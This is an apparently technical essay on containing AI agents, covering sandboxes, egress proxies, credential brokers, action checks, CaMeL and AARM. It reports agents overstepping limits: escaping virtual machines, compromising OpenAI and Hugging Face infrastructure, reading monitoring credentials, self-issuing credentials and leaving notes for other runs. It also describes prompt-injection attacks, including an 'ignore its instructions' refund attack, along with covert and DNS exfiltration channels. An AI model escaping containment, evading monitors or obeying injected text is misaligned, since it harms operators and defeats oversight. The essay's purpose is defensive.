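Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock on a six-core AMD computer with 8 GB of memory. A trivial command took about 6 ms under Sandlock, 5 ms more than without a sandbox. Docker, which runs software in containers, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. They then sent 100,000 requests from 50 simulated clients to the in-memory database Redis. Sandlock handled 75,200 writes a second, compared with 75,500 without isolation, a difference within the noise. Docker reached about 76% of the unisolated rate. Sandlock was slower than Docker when its supervisor had to handle each network message. A short exchange took 55 microseconds under Sandlock, 19 under Docker and 20 with no isolation. These are the developers' own tests on one machine. Their paper also gives start-up times of about 100 ms for Firecracker and 200 ms for gVisor, but does not describe how they obtained them.

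*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports on nine agents at a healthcare technology company. gVisor added 2–5 ms to opening each network connection and 20–40% to sequential file reads. The model took 500–3,000 ms to respond, so opening one new connection per response would add at most 1%. Maiti doesn't say how the figures were measured, and the company's migration to gVisor was still under way, so they may not describe the fleet in normal operation.

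None of this matters much for the shop, because even if each of its 200 daily refunds needed a new sandbox that took 300 ms to start, the total delay would be one minute a day. But a programming agent that runs 30 short commands a minute, each in a new sandbox, would spend nine seconds of every minute waiting. The operator can avoid most of this delay by keeping one sandbox for a whole session or, as Podala Narasimha suggests, by starting a pool of sandboxes in advance.

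Operators can also match the isolation to the risk. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) describes a Windows system whose preview offers process isolation and separate user sessions, with microVMs planned for high-risk work. Inconvenience may be a bigger obstacle to isolation than slowness. In Prasakis's informal survey of 68 people who use programming agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox.

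### Where to put the agent loop

The *agent loop*, the part of the runtime that repeatedly calls the model and acts on its replies, can run either inside the virtual machine that runs the generated code or outside it.

Anthropic has tried running the agent loop both inside and outside the virtual machine in Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work on a user's computer. In the first version, the loop ran inside, and no outside process had the authority to let a command bypass the virtual machine. Claude Code does have such a process, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get it to run a command outside the sandbox.

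The weakness of the first Cowork design was reliability. If the virtual machine failed to start, Claude could not help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. It considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limits which files and networks the code can reach. It also moved local tool servers, which give the agent extra tools, to the host, so the virtual machine no longer confines them.

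Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, originally had its agent loop, generated code and credentials all on one machine. In an early test, a credential expired and the agent used what it found in the runtime's source code to get a new one. The design had assumed that only the runtime could obtain credentials, but the agent could read the runtime's files. Microsoft concluded that better checks inside the runtime would not help, because the agent could modify or stop them. It now runs generated code and tools in a separate microVM for each agent, with a narrow connection to a trusted runtime outside.

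The two companies arrived at much the same layout, with the loop inside the virtual machine. This protects the host from the loop as well as from the generated code, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the parser gains control of only the guest. The loop stays out of the trusted computing base as long as the operator does not rely on it to enforce anything. The drawback is that the generated code may be able to alter the loop's checks and logs and read any key the loop holds.

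Running the loop outside the virtual machine keeps its checks and logs out of the code's reach. But the loop, its parser, its libraries and its connection to the virtual machine all become part of the trusted computing base, and they process text that an attacker may have written. The security advisories that Zhang and colleagues collected suggest that such software can contain many flaws.

The shop does not have to choose. Podala Narasimha treats the agent process itself as untrusted, runs it in its own container, puts generated code in another sandbox, and keeps credentials on separate tool servers. Ghosh leaves the agent in the microVM with its code but makes every decision about what may leave the microVM on the host. Either arrangement would suit version 2 better than running the agent loop on the shop's main server, because the shop would not have to trust a parser that reads customers'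 messages.

### The loss of visibility

Isolation also hides the candidate from the organization's own security software. Companies that evaluated Cowork asked Anthropic why their endpoint detection software, which watches a computer for suspicious activity, could not monitor what Claude was doing. Claude was running inside a virtual machine, which appeared to that software as a single opaque process. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

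Stronger isolation makes the script harder to monitor from the host. In a process sandbox or a container, the script's system calls reach the host's kernel, where monitoring tools can record them. Under gVisor, these tools record mainly the Sentry's own calls, and with a virtual machine they record little more than disk and network traffic. This is a drawback when testing a candidate, because the shop is running version 2 partly to find out how it behaves.

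The shop could install a monitor inside the guest, but a script that took over the guest could falsify the monitor's reports. Ghosh's host therefore records as fact only what crosses the boundary, such as a connection or a changed file, and not what the guest reports about itself. It does not separately record the processes that a command starts inside the guest. A sensible compromise is to use the guest's logs to study ordinary mistakes and the host's records to investigate a suspected attack.

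### Custom components

The connection between the guest and the host usually needs some custom code, and Anthropic found that its containment failed there. The hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor were dependable across its products, but a proxy it had built to restrict outgoing traffic let an attacker's upload through. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders also reported three flaws in Claude Code that involved code running before the user had agreed to trust a project. Anthropic had assumed it was safe to read a project's settings at that stage.

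Anthropic's explanation is that well-resourced attackers have tested the standard components for much longer than agents have existed. That is plausible, although a few incidents at one company can't establish a failure rate. Custom components also tend to have the harder task. A hypervisor keeps two machines apart, while a proxy has to determine whether each request is acceptable.

A careful design can require a lot of new code. Ghosh's system has about 25,600 lines, and automated tests that feed malformed input to its parsers led to nine findings, all since fixed. The shop should use standard components where it can and spend most of its review time on the code that connects them.

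### Whether a virtual machine is enough

*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports tests from that year in which an off-the-shelf virtual machine failed to contain a capable AI agent. The tests contradicted the assumption that general-purpose virtualisation software exposes few enough flaws to contain such an agent. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify also applies here, and software that supports decades of different hardware is too large to meet it.

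The security firm Trail of Bits recommends purpose-built isolation software, restricted access for the virtual machine and rapid patching, according to SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test*. Removing simulated devices, even a display, helps because each one is code on the host that processes input from the guest and that an attacker can target. Firecracker simulates only a few devices, and Ghosh removes the network card as well. The tester, quoted in a comment under Schneier's post, said that with Firecracker the agent could freeze the machine but did not escape, though it might have with more time.

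Patching closes known flaws, so operators should update the host and the guest before each candidate run. Ghosh's system accepts only specific versions of the guest kernel and Firecracker, which it verifies by checksum. This prevents anyone from substituting altered software, but someone has to update the approved versions whenever a fix is released.

The shop needs layers that fail independently to protect against flaws that nobody has reported yet. If two layers each miss one attack in 100 and their failures are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets through both. If a tenth of the attacks that defeat one layer also defeat the other, one in 1,000 gets through both. Landlock and seccomp are a weak pair because one flaw in the host's kernel can defeat both. A container inside a microVM is better because a flaw in the guest's kernel does not by itself give an attacker access to the host. Anthropic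 designed Cowork with six isolation mechanisms, two of which would still work if an attacker had full control of the guest.

The shop can also reduce the harm an escape could do. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session, so that nothing left by one user can affect the next. The host can be disposable too. Suppose the shop runs version 2 on a separate machine that holds nothing else and would cost £500 to rebuild, while the payments service enforces the £5,000 daily limit. If the isolation fails one time in ten, the expected harm is at most £5,050 a day. The earlier bound for the same failure rate was £44,500, because a failure exposed the whole payments account. The lower figure holds only if the machine has no route to the shop's other systems and no credentials that work on them.

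## Closing off networks, credentials and shared services

Data can leave a sandbox even if nothing breaks out of it. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) lists ways a borrowed program could pass a customer's private data to the program's owner. The program might write the data to a file the owner can read, or encode it in the amount of the bill if the owner charges for the service. It might also vary how heavily it loads the computer, so that a second program on the same machine could read a message from the changes in speed. Lampson called this use of system load a *covert channel*, meaning one that nobody intended for communication.

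His strictest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. Few useful programs can work that way, so he added a rule that any program a confined program calls must be either trustworthy or confined too. Version 2 has at least six channels that the shop needs to consider.

| Channel | How information could leave | How the shop can narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Network connections | Version 2 sends text to an outside address | Block every destination that the shop has not approved |
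| Name resolution | Version 2 looks up an internet name that contains the text, and the lookup reaches whoever runs that domain | Take name lookups away from the sandbox |
| Package mirror | The mirror stores text that others can read, or contacts an outside address on request | Provide a read-only copy with no internet access |
| Cache | One run leaves a file for another | Give each run its own cache |
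| Logs | An error message carries text to every person and program that reads the log | Record fixed fields and limit who reads them |
| Timing | Version 2 delays its replies in a pattern | Send replies at fixed intervals |

A model can leak data through the timing of its replies, a channel that is hard to close but slow. If version 2 can send each of its 200 daily replies either at once or a second late, someone who observes them all can receive 200 bits a day. At that rate, a list of 10,000 ten-digit phone numbers, about 332,000 bits, would take four and a half years to leak, but a 128-bit secret key would take less than a day. The shop gains more by never giving version 2 a valuable key than by sending replies at fixed intervals, which would reduce the leak but make customers wait.

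### Default-deny egress

*Egress* is traffic leaving the sandbox. Under *default-deny*, the shop blocks all of it and then permits the few connections that the work requires. Suppose one of version 2's scripts tries to send a spreadsheet to an outside address:

1. The sandbox has a single network connection, which leads to a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on its behalf. The script has no route to anywhere else.
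2. The script gives the proxy the name of the destination. It can't look up the name itself, because the sandbox has no access to name resolution.
3. The proxy compares the name with the shop's *allowlist* of approved destinations. If the name is missing, the proxy refuses the request and records the attempt.
4. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up the address, makes sure that it does not belong to the shop's internal network, and opens the connection.
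5. The proxy then checks the request itself, including the function it calls, the account it uses and the amount of data it carries.

A separate firewall should drop any traffic from the sandbox that bypasses the proxy. Some setups omit the firewall and the first step, and only set a variable that points programs to the proxy. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale from March 2026 that grades enforcement from 0 to 4. A proxy setting that the process can ignore scores 1, and a kernel-enforced rule that nobody can undo once it applies scores 3.

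NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, considers egress controls mandatory. It also wants a person to approve each exception separately, and considers a single approval for all later connections inadequate. Forgetting to list a needed connection stops legitimate work, but a firm boundary can also save effort. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that denies network access by default and allows writing only in the workspace, permission prompts fell by 84%.

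### What an allowlist entry grants

An allowlist entry permits every function reachable at that address. Anthropic learned this from an outsider's report about Claude Cowork, which needs to call Anthropic's own service to work. Hidden instructions in a workspace file could make Claude upload the user's other files to the attacker's account on that service. The sandbox's proxy worked as designed and let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist.

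Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations and now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant". To fix the problem, it added a second proxy that passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy rejects an attacker's key even though the destination is the same. It also blocks requests that would make the service fetch data from elsewhere.

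Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the check. An operator could avoid this by running the proxy on the host and giving each virtual machine its own connection to it, so that the proxy can identify the sender from outside the virtual machine.

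In October 2026, Willison, a software developer who writes about sandboxing, described a similar weakness that Parameter Labs had found in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT website accepted scripts from only a few domains, but one was YouTube, where a public function could return a script that an attacker had supplied. This was one step in a longer attack that could expose a user's private data. OpenAI has since fixed the weakness.

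The shop's payments provider may offer refunds, payouts to new bank accounts and exports of customer records, all at one address. Version 2 needs only the refunds, so the shop should list the function and the account as well as the address. Somebody will then have to update the entry when the provider changes its service.

### Credentials outside the sandbox

Even a list of permitted functions doesn't restrict whose order version 2 may refund. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of a gym agent whose permissions determined which endpoint it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI wants each authorisation to specify who the action is for, what it does, which resource it affects and under what conditions it is allowed.

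A *credential broker*, which runs outside the sandbox and holds the shop's real payments credential, can enforce such limits. When version 2 requests a £45 refund, the broker checks the order and attaches a credential that works only for that order, up to £45, for two minutes. Version 2 never sees this credential. The timing channel would be far too slow to leak it before it expired, and even if it did leak, a thief could do little with it.

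Some products handle secrets more simply. In Deno Sandbox, Willison explains, the code sees only a placeholder, and a proxy swaps in the real secret when a request goes to an approved host. In November 2026, he and the research lab Prime Radiant released three sandbox servers that can do the same. NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets from the agent in this way but does not list it among its mandatory controls.

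With substitution, Version 2 could not copy the payments key, but it could still do everything the key permits at that host. The shop therefore needs to limit what each credential permits as well as hide it. CoSAI adds that when one agent or service delegates to another, the authority should narrow at each step.

The shop must also be able to withdraw access without version 2's cooperation. Anthropic keeps the user's credentials on the host and gives the Cowork virtual machine a limited token for each session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's credentials. In the shop, the broker would stop issuing credentials and the payments service would reject those already issued. If the payments service cannot check with the broker each time, an old credential keeps working until it expires, up to two minutes after it was issued.

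### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 while looking for answers to OpenAI's internal cyber security tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the containment had more to prevent.

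The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they installed software through an internet-connected package service inside OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's technical report, this let agents install necessary packages while reducing outside access. The design depended on the service only fetching packages, whatever requests a run sent it. Lampson's rule already covered this case, because OpenAI had confined the agents but not the program they called.

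OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and even a more careful review might have missed the flaws in the package service because nobody had reported them before. But any such flaw in a service connected to both untrusted code and the internet can give that code a way out. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, thinks an open-weight model from 2025 with suitable software could also have escaped, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. He cites no test of this, and the number of unknown flaws involved suggests the models' ability mattered too.

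OpenAI also meant most runs to be isolated from one another. Each had its own container, but many used the same credential for the package service, which let them write as well as read. An agent in one run could therefore leave a note for the next without exploiting any flaw, and agents used the service to share what they had found.

Letting runs communicate greatly increases the risk. Suppose each of 100 runs has an independent 1% chance of finding a way out. If the runs are isolated, one finds a way out on average. The chance that at least one does is 63%, so if that run can tell all the others, the average rises to as many as 63. A shared credential also makes it harder to see which run did what, or to cut off one run without cutting off the rest.

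The tasks gave agents a reason to look for help. The test had 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In the first message, left during a training run in May, an agent asked for a file that its task needed but its sandbox did not have. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in when it let them reason for longer.

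The design had assumed that an agent without the means to finish a task would stop. The shop could make the same mistake if it tested version 2 on an order that was missing from the database and gave it no way to report the problem. A tool for handing the case to an employee would take little work to add, and a test that includes impossible cases would show whether version 2 uses it. Removing those cases would make trouble during the test less likely, but the shop would not learn how version 2 behaves when it gets stuck.

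### What OpenAI changed

After agent activity crashed the package service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the known weak points. Agents had internet access again less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. This first fix had removed particular flaws, but untrusted runs could still write to the service, and the service could still reach the internet.

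The later changes go further. OpenAI is restricting outgoing network traffic to a small set of approved destinations. High-risk runs may have no internet access, directly or through another service, except to a service that supplies cached web content for specific tasks. Gateways and separate firewalls enforce these limits, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop a run or a compromised service from changing its own network rules.

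OpenAI requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with network isolation at both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these machines can reach. This addresses the failed assumption most directly, but it means rebuilding or giving up every convenience that researchers shared between runs. OpenAI acknowledges significant cost and delays to its research.

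Monitoring had failed in two ways. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before acting, but these tests ran without them. Staff also let the work continue after receiving warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw the message board in use in May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test.

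OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When a severe alert arrives, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring methods.

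Monitoring tools also need protection from the systems they monitor. Axios reports that the agents were able to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An operator should keep such credentials where an intruder who controls the test environment can't reach them.

Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model after an agent used name resolution to reach an outside chatbot. Each name lookup is itself a message, and blocking web traffic does not stop it. Name resolution is easy to overlook because it seems to be only a step before communication.

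### Green's argument about shared stores

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, notes in a passage that Willison quotes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package cache during the July incident, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Green argues that an AI worm needs only text that hijacks an agent and an agent that will carry the text to another. Such text could also spread through email, Slack and shared documents among the personal agents that people now use.

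If he is right, perfectly isolating each agent would not be enough. The instructions travel through a service that every agent has permission to use, and they take effect when the next agent reads them, without any sandbox failing.

OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on, and one that doubted its authority went ahead after a peer told it to. Green also cites a finding by OpenAI's alignment group that models will spread self-replicating prompt injections, though he had seen no such attack outside research. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had identified AI worms as a new threat.

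Anthropic found this problem by accident. After the exercise in which a deceived employee ran a malicious prompt, colleagues posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. Anthropic added a distinctive string to the thread to detect any agent that picked up the prompt.

Some of OpenAI's agents, however, read the message board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. Such refusals slow a worm's spread but don't necessarily stop it. If each hijacked agent's text reaches 20 others and one in ten obeys it, the number of hijacked agents still doubles at each step.

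### Removing the shared store

One reply to Green is that operators can remove the shared store. Docker, which sells container software, recommends in its post *17,600 Actions* separating read permission from write permission, controlling where agents can leave lasting data, and comparing activity across runs.

**Each run gets its own package mirror**, a copy of the packages that the operator deletes afterwards. If the packages take up 2 GB, full copies for 200 runs a day would mean writing 400 GB. Sharing one read-only copy, with a small private layer on top for each run, avoids most of that. The larger problem is that somebody must decide in advance which packages to include. A missing package can make a task impossible, and the July incident shows how agents may respond to impossible tasks.

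**One-way feeds.** The operator can send packages and data into the test environment over a link that carries nothing back. The textbook chapter *Advanced Cryptographic Engineering* mentions *data diodes*, devices that pass data in only one direction, among the mechanisms government systems use to keep the trusted computing base small. Because the test environment cannot request a missing file or confirm a delivery over the link, the operator has to send more than each run is likely to need. The link also does not make the incoming data safe. If an attacker plants instructions in a package description, every run receives them.

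**No shared writable state.** In the strictest arrangement, no run can change anything that another run will read. This removes Green's route, but it also prevents agents from sharing a memory or building on each other's work. The rule is harder to keep during training than with a candidate whose weights are fixed, because what happens in one training run changes the weights that later runs use. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the July incident, and the agents that rebuilt the message board had trained while the earlier board existed.

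The shop can't follow the strictest rule completely once version 2 handles real refunds. If one run refunds a kettle, the next needs a record of it, or it may refund the same kettle again. But the shop can limit what that record holds. If version 2 may choose any amount from one penny to £100, each refund can carry about 13 bits of hidden information. At fifty refunds a day, that is about 83 bytes, or roughly one line of text. Checking each amount against the order total reduces this further. A free-text notes field could carry a full set of instructions in a single entry, so the shop should leave it out or keep agents from reading it.

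The reply therefore works well for candidates under test, whose packages and data the operator can choose beforehand, but much less well for agents in production. Email and Slack exist to carry free text between people, and an agent that answers customers has to read their messages and write back. A customer's own agent may read version 2's message, and the shop does not control that agent's sandbox.

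## Checking each proposed action before it takes effect

Version 2 needs a route to the payments service to pay refunds, but neither the sandbox nor the network rules can distinguish good refunds from bad ones on that route. The shop therefore uses a policy enforcement point to check each refund before payment. Like Anderson's reference monitor, it can't stop requests that bypass it.

### The algorithm

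An enforcement point for version 2 could work like this:

```
handle(model_output, session):
    call = parse(model_output)            # a typed call or nothing
    if call is invalid: log it, return DENY
    action = freeze(normalise(call))      # one fixed object
    lock the records that action names
    facts = look_up(action)               # from the shop's database
    decision = decide(session.principal, action.operation,
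                      action.resource, facts)
    log(action, facts, decision)
    if decision is not ALLOW: return decision
    permit = issue(hash(action), uses = 1, lifetime = 2 minutes)
    result = execute(action, permit)
    log(result)
    return result
```

The parser accepts only a *typed call*, which names a tool and gives each field a value of a fixed type, such as an order number and an amount. If version 2 writes "please refund the kettle" instead, another program has to interpret the sentence. An O'Reilly article points out that only a second language model could do that, and an attacker may fool it in the same way. Sometimes a value exists only in prose, as when a customer writes "you owe me £45". Version 2 may extract the figure, but the shop pays nothing until the check compares it with the records.

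Normalising puts each value into one standard form, for example by converting every amount to pence. File paths also need normalising, because a shared folder can contain a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. Anthropic warns that a program must follow the link before it decides whether the path is inside the folder.

The check reads the order total, earlier refunds and the order's owner from the *system of record*, the database that the shop treats as authoritative. It gets the customer's identity from the login. Version 2 supplies only the order number and the amount, and the check treats both as unverified.

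The decision depends on the principal (the person or program on whose behalf the action is taken), the operation, the resource and the conditions. The shop's rule might allow the logged-in customer to get a refund on their own order if total refunds on it don't exceed the order total. The resource matters because an agent can use a permitted function on the wrong resource. The gym agent that CoSAI describes had permission to call the function it used to cancel a stranger's booking.

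The permit is valid for only one call, whereas a program could use the credential broker's two-minute credential twice before it expired. The permit contains a *hash* of the action, a short fingerprint that changes if any field changes. The payments service computes the hash of the call it receives, refuses the call if that hash differs from the one in the permit, and marks the permit as used. If the connection drops before the result arrives, the executor can resend the call with the same permit, and the payments service returns the first result instead of paying again.

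The shop logs each decision before executing the action, so a crash partway through still leaves a record. CoSAI recommends linking log entries by hash so that an auditor can detect later alterations without trusting whoever stores the log. It also recommends alerts on refused actions, because operators would otherwise not know that an action was blocked.

### Why the check and the execution need the same object

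Suppose version 2 writes a refund amount as "1.000". The check reads this as one pound and approves it. The payments service uses the German number format, in which the dot separates thousands, and pays £1,000. Both programs worked correctly, but the shop paid an amount that the check had not approved.

The algorithm avoids this by interpreting the model's text once and freezing the result. The check, the permit and the payment all use that frozen object, and no later step rereads the original text. For a similar reason, Sandlock's supervisor copies a network address before checking it.

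The facts also must not change between the check and the payment. If two refund requests for the same kettle arrive together, both checks may find no earlier refund and pass. Locking the order's record makes the second request wait until the shop has recorded the first.

### Google's $10,000 refund

In August 2026 Google published a refund agent much like the shop's, along with an attack to test it. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a customer whose $149 order supposedly arrived damaged. The customer tells the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000 and run a script that prints the host's environment variables, which often hold secret keys.

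Google places three controls outside the model. Each agent signs its database writes with its own key, and the database verifies the signature before it accepts a write. Generated scripts run under gVisor with no network, 64 MB of memory and a five-second time limit. A gateway applies fixed rules to incoming prompts, database commands and outgoing replies.

| Attempt | Control that deals with it | What happens |
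|---|---|---|
| The deceived agent writes a $10,000 refund | Gateway | It blocks the database command |
| A script looks for the host's keys | Sandbox | The script can read only the sandbox's own variables |
| A script sends data to an outside address | Sandbox | There is no network connection |
| The agent's reply contains a secret key | Gateway | It blocks text that matches known key formats |
| An intruder changes a stored refund from $149 to $10,000 | Signature | A later audit finds that the signature no longer matches |

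The signature would not stop the $10,000 refund, because the deceived agent would sign its own request. The signature shows which agent made the request and whether anyone altered the record afterwards. If the enforcement point held the signing key and signed only approved actions, the signature would also show that the check had happened.

The gateway code printed in the post is a sketch. It searches the database command for the characters "149.00" instead of reading the refund as a number and looking up the order. It would therefore pass a refund of $1,149.00, which contains those characters. It would also block a refund of $120, which can be legitimate because the agent's normal work includes deducting restocking charges. The prompt filter looks for a handful of phrases, none of which appear in the post's own attack. The shop can put its gateway in the same place, but its rule should compare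 the number 10,000 with the order total in the database.

### Two models and a controller

The shop can check a refund because it has a record of every fact it needs. It has less to check other actions against. If a customer asks for a receipt to be sent to a new email address, the shop has no record showing that the address is right, but it can still keep track of where the address came from.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a *quarantined* model that has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model can have the controller display `$VAR1` without reading its contents. The one exception is that when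 the quarantined model only picks from a fixed list of categories, the controller can confirm that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. He also had not noticed that hidden instructions can change the values in the plan, even though they cannot change the plan itself. If the plan is to email a receipt to the address in a message, an attacker who controls the message can have the quarantined model return the attacker's address.

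### CaMeL

Google DeepMind published a remedy in 2025 called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the receipt, the program might be:

```
message = read_message(812)
address = quarantined_model("Find the address for the receipt", message)
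receipt = get_receipt(812)
send_email(to = address, attachment = receipt)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value depends on. It gives each value tags, called *capabilities*, that identify the value's source and who may read it. Here `address` comes from `message`, which a customer wrote, so the interpreter marks `address` as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy for `send_email` might allow an address from the customer's account and require approval for any other.

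*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines the resulting guarantee in two parts. The first is *control-flow integrity*, which means the agent carries out only a plan derived from the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs but cannot add a step. The second is that the policy applies to every tool call. Neither part ensures that a value is correct, so a quarantined model can still misread an address or write a misleading summary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL also assumes an honest user. It therefore would not have helped the Anthropic employee who ran a colleague's malicious prompt.

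The first part of the guarantee does not automatically extend to agents that call other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that text one agent had treated as untrusted could enter a second agent's instructions. In their tests of multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it separately. When the agents also passed instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, no attack succeeded.

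Even within a single agent, CaMeL's tracking can miss information that a program reveals by *not* taking a branch, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They also note that CaMeL has no mathematical proof of soundness comparable to the one they give for their own system.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Most measurements of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office, banking, messaging and travel tasks and hides attacks in the data they read. Tallam and Miller report a 67% completion rate for CaMeL. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces later published scores for two models, and *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an independent run of CaMeL's released code through an adapter.

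| Run | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with o4-mini-high | 1 of 963 | 62.5% to 81.4%, depending on the task area | *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* |
| CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 963 | 1.4% to 53.8%, depending on the task area | *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* |
| CaMeL's code in an adapted run | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) | *SecureClaw* |

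The security result holds across all three runs, but the completion rate depends heavily on the model and the set-up. SecureClaw, a rival system, completed 59 of the same 97 tasks, though its developers had more reason to tune it than to tune the adapter for CaMeL.

An agent that stops early is also hard to attack. *MetaPermit* (2026), which introduces another rival system, reports 5,581 cases in its tests where CaMeL blocked the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of these (84%), the agent stopped after at most two tool calls, so the low attack rate in that experiment came partly from agents that had barely started.

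Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. CaMeL-style designs also need more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that one such design for computer-use agents added 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used. A comparable design that called its planner again at every step added 29.6 times as many.

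CaMeL would help little with the refund queue. The privileged model could not read the customer's message, so it would write nearly the same short program for every request, and the shop could write that program once by hand. CaMeL is more useful for an office assistant whose users ask for something different each time.

### AARM

The enforcement point above considers one action and the shop's records. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) argues that an enforcement point should also consider the agent's earlier actions. AARM is an open specification by an independent researcher, intended to let buyers compare products against common requirements.

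An AARM system intercepts each action and evaluates it against both the policy and a record of the session, which includes the user's original request, earlier actions and the kinds of data the agent has read. It can then allow the action, deny it, modify its parameters, pause it for a person's approval, or defer it until more information arrives. The shop might defer a refund while the warehouse confirms that a returned kettle has arrived. The system records each decision in a receipt that reveals later tampering.

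Errico describes four places to put it:

| Placement | What the operator must control | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway between agent and tools | The network | The agent's code cannot avoid it if all tool traffic goes through it | It may not receive the user's original request |
| Library inside the runtime | The agent's code | It has the whole conversation | Code that calls a tool directly avoids it |
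| Monitor in the host's kernel | The host | It is the hardest to bypass | It handles system calls and cannot recognise a refund |
| Hook provided by the agent's vendor | Only the policy | It works for agents that run on the vendor's servers | The customer has to trust the vendor's implementation |

AARM treats the model, the runtime, user messages, tool results and the agent's memory as untrusted. It trusts the enforcement system, the policies and their authors, the cryptographic keys, and the operating system, network and hardware underneath. It trusts tools and human approvers only partly, since a tool can ignore its parameters and an approver can be deceived.

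Errico assumes the runtime may be compromised, yet accepts a library inside it as sufficient for conformance. He does acknowledge that this carries a higher risk of bypass. If version 2's runtime can run generated code in the same process, that code may be able to switch the library off. The shop would do better to put the binding check in a gateway and use the library only to send context to the gateway.

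AARM and O'Reilly's article disagree about how much context should count. To detect an agent that has drifted from its task, AARM suggests measuring the *semantic distance* between the user's request and the current action, which requires a model to compare the two texts. O'Reilly's article says the check must be deterministic code, because a second model can be fooled like the first. Both positions are workable if a semantic score can only make a decision stricter. A high score could then refer a refund to an employee for review, but a low score could never authorise a payment that the fixed rules forbid. AARM also lets strong contextual evidence turn a default refusal into permission, which gives an attacker a reason to fake that evidence.

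### What companies have deployed

Gateways for agents have become commercial products. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* describes an Agent Gateway that can apply policy to every connection between agents, or between an agent and a tool. Some related controls are still in preview. The gateway denies connections by default, which caused problems for its users. *Driving Developer Excellence* reports that Google rewrote its setup instructions to allow essential Google services automatically, because the gateway could otherwise block an agent's internal calls to the platform.

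Google Cloud says the gateway keeps agents from unauthorised endpoints, so customers still have to write rules about orders and amounts. A gateway that judged each connection separately would not satisfy AARM either, which also requires a record of the session.

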